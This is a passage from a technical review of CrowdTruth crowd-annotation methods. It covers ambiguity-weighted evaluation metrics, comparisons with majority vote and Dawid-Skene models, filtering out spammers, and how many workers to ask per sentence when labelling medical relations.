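The students did not have enough time to label all 3,984 sentences, so the larger experiment compared the crowd's labels only with those from distant supervision. It used the same test sentences and kept the crowd's threshold at 0.5.

| Relation | Source of labels | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Crowd | 0.538 | 0.790 | 0.640 |
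| Cause | Distant supervision | 0.475 | 0.889 | 0.619 |
| Treat | Crowd | 0.876 | 0.887 | 0.880 |
| Treat | Distant supervision | 0.808 | 0.678 | 0.736 |

The crowd-trained models also made fewer errors. For "cause", accuracy was 0.773 with crowd labels and 0.705 with distant supervision, and both McNemar's test (p = 0.001) and F1 favour the crowd-trained model. The difference for "treat" is much larger, and the choice of threshold is unlikely to explain it. These are the strongest results in the two studies, though they show only that crowd labels work better than labels from a cheap automatic method.

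More training data did not help every model. The F1 of the crowd-trained "cause" model stayed at about 0.64, and the F1 of the distant supervision model for "treat" fell from 0.856 to 0.736. Dumitrache and colleagues think ambiguous sentences in the larger training set lowered the "treat" model's performance, but they did not test this explanation separately.

They also conclude that training with weights improves performance. This experiment cannot show that, because the crowd and distant supervision gave different answers as well as different weights. A direct test would be to train one model on the crowd's weighted labels and another on the same labels without weights.

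Later evidence on weighting is mixed. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (Kang and Mussmann, 2026) compares models trained with and without extra weight on clear examples, using an error rate that also gives clear examples more weight. Weighted training reduced this error by 14.5% on images of injured turkeys, raised it by 6.6% on plant photographs, and made little difference on toxic comments. The plant weights came from a language model's confidence ratings, while the turkey and comment weights came from human votes.

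### Precision and recall weighted by ambiguity

Ordinary precision and recall count every error equally, even on sentences that people find unclear. The 2018 paper proposes versions that use the crowd's sentence-relation score, s, as a weight:

P′ = Σ s × TP / (Σ s × TP + Σ (1 − s) × FP)

R′ = Σ s × TP / (Σ s × TP + Σ s × FN)

F1′ = 2P′R′ / (P′ + R′)

For each sentence, TP is 1 if the model correctly finds the relation, FP is 1 if it reports a relation that is absent according to the test labels, and FN is 1 if it misses one. Each is otherwise 0. Suppose a model finds "cause" in two sentences, correctly in one with a score of 0.9 and wrongly in one with a score of 0.6. Ordinary precision is 0.5. Weighted precision is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4), or 0.69, because the error counts for only 0.4.

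These measures favour the crowd because its own scores determine how much each error counts. An error counts less when the crowd was more confident in the wrong label. For example, the insulin sentence scored 0.949 for "treat", but its test label is negative. If a model trained on crowd labels repeats this mistake, the error counts for only 0.051.

The first version, introduced by Dumitrache and colleagues in 2015, does not have this flaw. Its weight is s when the crowd's label is positive and 1 − s when it is negative, so the insulin mistake would count for 0.949. But the weighted results for the crowd-trained and expert-trained "cause" models are the same in both papers, so it is unclear which formula produced them.

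Weighting raised the F1 of the crowd's labels for "cause" from 0.907 to 0.963 and that of the experts' labels from 0.844 to 0.861. Dumitrache and colleagues take the increases as evidence that unclear sentences are harder for both people and machines. The best support comes from the distant supervision model, which was trained without the crowd's answers. Its F1 on "cause" also rose, from 0.575 to 0.606, so its errors tended to fall on sentences where the crowd's support for the test label was weaker.

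The 2018 paper misprints the weighted F1 of the single-worker "cause" model as 0.658, the same as the expert-trained model's. The printed weighted precision and recall, 0.545 and 0.478, give an F1 of about 0.51, and the 2015 paper reports 0.507.

Kang and Mussmann found a similar pattern with their weighted error rate. On toxic comments, a model with an ordinary error rate of 5.3% had a weighted rate of 1.8%, because most of its mistakes were on comments the annotators disagreed on. Across their datasets, the two rates ranked methods in almost the same order, so a weighted measure can make every model look better without changing which one is best.

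Test labels can also be probabilities instead of yes or no. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, uses the annotators' votes to estimate the probability that each item is positive. If that probability is 0.7 and the model labels the item positive, the item adds 0.7 to the true positives and 0.3 to the false positives. This method could have let the researchers keep the 47 sentences they dropped from the medical data.

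## Choosing how to combine the answers and how many workers to ask

Dumitrache and colleagues compared CrowdTruth's labels with majority-vote labels on four tasks, a comparison the medical studies did not make. They used version 1.1, so their results apply to the older cosine score, not the 2.0 formulas.

### The four-task comparison

In the two closed tasks, workers chose relations for 975 medical sentences and matched 3,019 tweets to eight news events from 2014. In the two open-ended tasks, they highlighted the words that describe events in 200 news sentences and typed keywords for 284 sound recordings.

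| Task | Workers per unit | CrowdTruth threshold | CrowdTruth F1 | Majority vote F1 | Expert F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical relations | 15 | 0.6 | 0.908 | 0.847 | 0.895 |
| Tweets | 7 | 0.4 | 0.955 | 0.932 | – |
| News events | 15 | 0.05 | 0.956 | 0.544 | 0.963 |
| Sounds | 10 | 0.1 | 0.843 | 0.258 | 0.45 |

CrowdTruth's lead over majority vote was statistically significant on all four tasks and came from higher recall. On the news sentences, the two methods had almost the same precision (0.984 and 0.985), but CrowdTruth recovered 93% of the event words and majority vote only 38%. Majority vote requires half of the workers to highlight the same word, which is too strict for this task.

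It is less clear that the CrowdTruth formula explains the method's lead over majority vote. Dumitrache and colleagues tried a range of thresholds for CrowdTruth and reported the one with the highest F1 on each task. They kept the majority-vote cut-off at half of the workers, except that the most popular answer counted when none reached half. They did not test a plain vote share with a tuned cut-off, which would separate the effect of the formula from that of the threshold. Worker quality cannot explain the lead either, because the researchers removed low-quality workers before applying both methods.

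On any single unit, the cosine and the vote share rank the answers in the same order, because each divides an answer's votes by a number that is the same for every answer. They can differ only in how many votes an answer needs to be accepted. If 15 workers each tick one medical relation, majority vote requires eight votes to accept a relation. At CrowdTruth's threshold of 0.6, a relation needs seven votes if the other eight all go to a single rival, but only three if the other twelve each go to a different option. Requiring fewer votes when the rest are scattered might work better than a fixed vote share, but the experiment did not test this.

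On the open-ended tasks, the thresholds were so low that the formula made little difference. In a news sentence where all 15 workers highlight the same three words, a fourth word needs only two votes to reach 0.05. For the sounds, the researchers accepted every keyword from the remaining workers as correct. Keeping every keyword would therefore have given perfect precision and at least as much recall as CrowdTruth, so its F1 would have been at least CrowdTruth's 0.843.

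The expert score for sounds is also easy to misread. The "experts" were the people who created the recordings, and their keywords counted as correct too. CrowdTruth recovered 73% of the accepted keywords and the experts 29%, so the two lists barely overlapped. The crowd scored much higher mostly because ten people type more keywords than one.

### The relabelled cases

Where the crowd and the experts disagreed, one of the authors decided which label was correct. One sentence describes a trial that found black cohosh effective for hot flashes but did not find estrogen effective, "which casts doubt on the study's validity". The expert label for "treat" between estrogen and hot flashes was negative, the crowd's score was 0.73, and the author sided with the crowd. The crowd's reading is defensible, since the result casts doubt on the trial only if estrogen works, but the reader has to infer that.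 In the news task, some of the disagreement arose because the experts followed strict grammatical rules about what counts as an event, while the workers' instructions were very loose.

Dumitrache and colleagues also scored the methods against the expert labels alone, to address the worry that these decisions favoured CrowdTruth. CrowdTruth kept its lead on the news sentences and the sounds, but majority vote did essentially as well on the medical task. They present this check as evidence that the relabelling was not biased, but it is weak evidence for the medical task, where CrowdTruth's lead depends on the relabelled cases. The author may have judged those cases correctly, since the medical students did make mistakes, but a second judge who did not know where each label came from would have made the result more convincing.

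### Models that estimate each worker's errors

The main alternative to weighted voting is a family of statistical models that began with Dawid and Skene in 1979. A Dawid-Skene model assumes that every unit has one true label. It starts from a guess, usually the majority vote, and uses it to estimate how often each worker gives each answer when each label is correct. It then uses these error rates to recalculate the probability of each label, and repeats the two steps until the results settle. For a unit with answers a(w) from workers w, the probability that label q is correct is proportional to:

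p(q) × Π π(w, q, a(w))

Here p(q) is how common label q is, and π(w, q, a(w)) is how often worker w gives the answer a(w) when q is correct. The product is over all the workers who annotated the unit.

Multiplying probabilities can give a different result from adding weighted votes. Suppose "cause" and "side effect" are equally common, two workers who are right 60% of the time choose "side effect", and one who is right 90% of the time chooses "cause". The odds in favour of "cause" are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1. If each vote were weighted by the worker's accuracy, "side effect" would win by 1.2 to 0.9. The model can also use consistent mistakes. If a worker regularly chooses "side effect" where "cause" is correct, that worker's "side effect" becomes evidence for "cause", whereas CrowdTruth would only reduce the worker's weight.

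The model's main drawback for CrowdTruth's purposes is that it assumes each sentence has one true label. When workers split over an ambiguous sentence, the model represents the split as uncertainty about which label is right rather than as support for two readings. For tasks like the medical one, where several relations can hold at once, a project would need a separate yes-or-no model for each relation.

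### An independent test of version 2.0

McCluskey, Enshaei and Hasan (2021), in *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers*, compared majority vote, CrowdTruth 2.0 and Dawid-Skene on simulated answers. They gave each worker a random accuracy, from 51% to 99% in the higher-skill settings and from roughly guessing level to 80% in the lower-skill ones. They also varied the number of labels from 2 to 20, the number of workers from 3 to 40 and, for the lower-skill workers, the number of items from 50 to 2,000. They ran each combination ten times. They chose the highest-scoring label for each item, so the comparison does not depend on tuned thresholds.

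| Significant result | Higher skill (70 settings) | Lower skill (420 settings) |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid-Skene beats majority vote | 5 | 59 |
| CrowdTruth beats majority vote | 3 | 55 |
| Dawid-Skene beats CrowdTruth | 0 | 13 |
| CrowdTruth beats Dawid-Skene | 0 | 14 |

McCluskey and colleagues mention no correction for running so many tests. At the 5% level they used, chance alone would produce three or four differences in 70 comparisons, so the higher-skill results are weak evidence of a difference between the methods. In 420 comparisons, chance would produce about 21. The 27 differences between CrowdTruth and Dawid-Skene are not far above that, but the 55 and 59 wins over majority vote are too many to be luck. Dawid-Skene's 13 wins over CrowdTruth probably reflect a real advantage, because all of them occurred with two labels and at least 13 workers. CrowdTruth's 14 wins were scattered across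 the settings, and it beat both other methods in only six.

CrowdTruth beat majority vote most often with five or seven labels, which accounted for 59% of its wins. With three lower-skill workers, its results were identical to majority vote in every run. This is unsurprising, because a weighted vote can overturn a two-to-one majority only if the lone worker has more weight than the other two combined. CrowdTruth had no significant advantage in 87% of the lower-skill settings, though a small gain could easily go undetected with only ten runs per setting.

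The simulation also left out the conditions that both methods were designed to handle. It chose wrong answers at random, so no item was more ambiguous than another and no pair of labels was especially easy to confuse. The results are therefore evidence about weighting workers by quality, but not about measuring ambiguity.

### Later alternatives

Item response models, which come from educational testing, allow for difficult items as well as unreliable workers. In the simplest version, the chance of a correct answer depends on the worker's ability minus the item's difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal. This resembles CrowdTruth's attempt to separate unclear sentences from careless workers, but the model still assumes each item has one correct answer. In *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) tested such models on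 six real crowd datasets and found them more stable than most of the alternatives, but not always the best.

Wullschleger and colleagues also tested methods that train a classifier on the individual answers without combining them first. In one approach, the classifier predicts the true label, a model of worker error converts this into a prediction of each worker's answer, and training reduces the gap between predicted and actual answers. Some of these methods had a higher F1 than training on majority-vote labels, but none significantly improved both F1 and calibration, which is how well a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. Calibration matters when a classifier's confidence is used to measure ambiguity.

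How answers are combined can modestly affect a classifier trained on them. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) used simulated votes and found that Dawid-Skene labels improved one text classifier's F1 by 1.2 to 1.8 points over majority vote. Weighting votes by worker reliability, which is closer to CrowdTruth's approach, improved F1 only with seven votes per item, by 0.6 points. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (2025) identifies cases in which majority vote is guaranteed to give the same labels as the theoretically optimal method.

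### Using the scores to remove workers

Some projects use CrowdTruth mainly to find spammers, workers who answer without doing the task properly. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested the worker quality score (WQS) for this purpose on two datasets with known spammers. One contained safety ratings of 350 chatbot conversations by 123 people, 19 of them spammers. The other was an opinion survey of 207 crowd workers, 40 of them spammers. The researchers removed the lowest-scoring workers and checked how many were spammers.

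On the safety ratings, removing workers by WQS soon became a less accurate way to classify people than removing nobody. Average pairwise agreement corrected for chance and MACE, a statistical model of spamming, both did better than removing nobody as long as they removed fewer than 10% of the workers. On the survey, no method improved on removing nobody. CrowdTruth also reduced the variety of the remaining answers more than the other methods did.

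Tests with simulated spammers help explain the result. All three methods caught workers who answered at random, but CrowdTruth missed those who always gave the most common answer, since they agree with many other people. Most real spammers were hard to tell apart from honest workers, and the recognizable ones tended to repeat the same answer. The conformity problem in the 2.0 formulas can therefore cause a filter based on agreement to keep lazy workers and remove honest ones who disagree with the majority. Both datasets concern opinions, however, and the filter may work better on medical sentences, where more questions have a clear answer. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing less than 5% of workers based on their answers, and adding other evidence such as test questions and the time spent on the task.

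### How many workers per unit

For the medical sentences, Dumitrache and colleagues added workers one at a time and measured how much each one changed the balance of votes. The balance was stable at 10 workers, partly because a tenth vote usually changes a total less than a second vote does. They also tracked label quality, which peaked at 12 workers and then fell, but the fall means little because only 149 sentences had 15 or more workers. They found no significant improvement beyond 10 workers, and required at least 10 for each sentence after removing low-quality workers.

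The numbers differ somewhat in the four-task study, where F1 levelled off at about 8 workers for the medical sentences, 5 for the tweets and 10 for the news sentences. For the sounds, F1 was still rising at 10 workers, which is expected when nearly every new keyword counts as correct.

Ten workers may be enough for a yes-or-no label but not for a precise measure of ambiguity. If half of all potential workers would choose a relation, the share who choose it in a random group of 10 has a standard error of 0.16. The error falls to 0.13 with 15 workers and 0.08 with 40. With only 10 workers, a sentence with 40% support can easily look like one with 60%.

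### More workers or more sentences

With a fixed budget, asking more people about each sentence means labelling fewer sentences. Welty studied this trade-off with Deepak Pandita, Flip Korn and Christopher Homan in *Forest vs Tree* (2025), for test sets used to compare two AI models. They simulated one model that answers as people do and another with added noise, then looked for the smallest number of human ratings that would reliably show the difference.

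The best number of ratings per item depended on the measure. When they scored the models against the most popular human answer, one or a few ratings per item usually worked best. For a dataset of toxic comments, this took 2,500 ratings, one per comment. When they compared the full spread of answers, 1,000 ratings were enough, but with 120 people rating each comment. For tweets about jobs, which had 12 possible answers, even the first measure worked best with 100 ratings per tweet. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) recommends more items for checking agreement with the majority and more raters for capturing the range of opinion.

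In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found that even 5 to 10 ratings per item were too few for many common measures. Their simulations assumed a new group of raters for each item. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) kept the same raters together across batches of toxic comments, and the number of ratings needed to compare accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. Keeping the same raters is closer to how a CrowdTruth project works, since each worker labels many sentences.

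*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rating each document once gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. It compared only one rating with two, so it does not conflict with the finding that dozens of ratings help to measure the spread of opinion. All these studies concern test sets for comparing models, and the best balance between number of items and ratings per item may be different for training data.

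### A short decision guide

The 2.0 scores are reliable only if workers share enough units, so that is the first thing to check. The next step is for someone to label a sample by hand without seeing the crowd's answers, then use half of it to choose a cut-off and the other half to test it. The CrowdTruth library reports both the plain vote share and the weighted unit-annotation score, which makes the missing baseline easy to try, though each score needs its own cut-off.

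A vote share is enough if the two scores perform about equally well on the test half. This is likely when most workers are careful or each unit has only three to five answers. Open-ended tasks that aim to collect every reasonable answer should use a very low cut-off and include test questions to catch careless workers.

The 2.0 scores are more likely to help when worker quality varies widely, at least 10 people label each unit, and the task has about five to seven options. They are also useful for finding unclear sentences and inconsistent answer options, even if the final labels come from a vote share. If each unit has one correct answer and there are two or three options, Dawid-Skene is the better first choice, preferably with at least 10 workers and 500 units.
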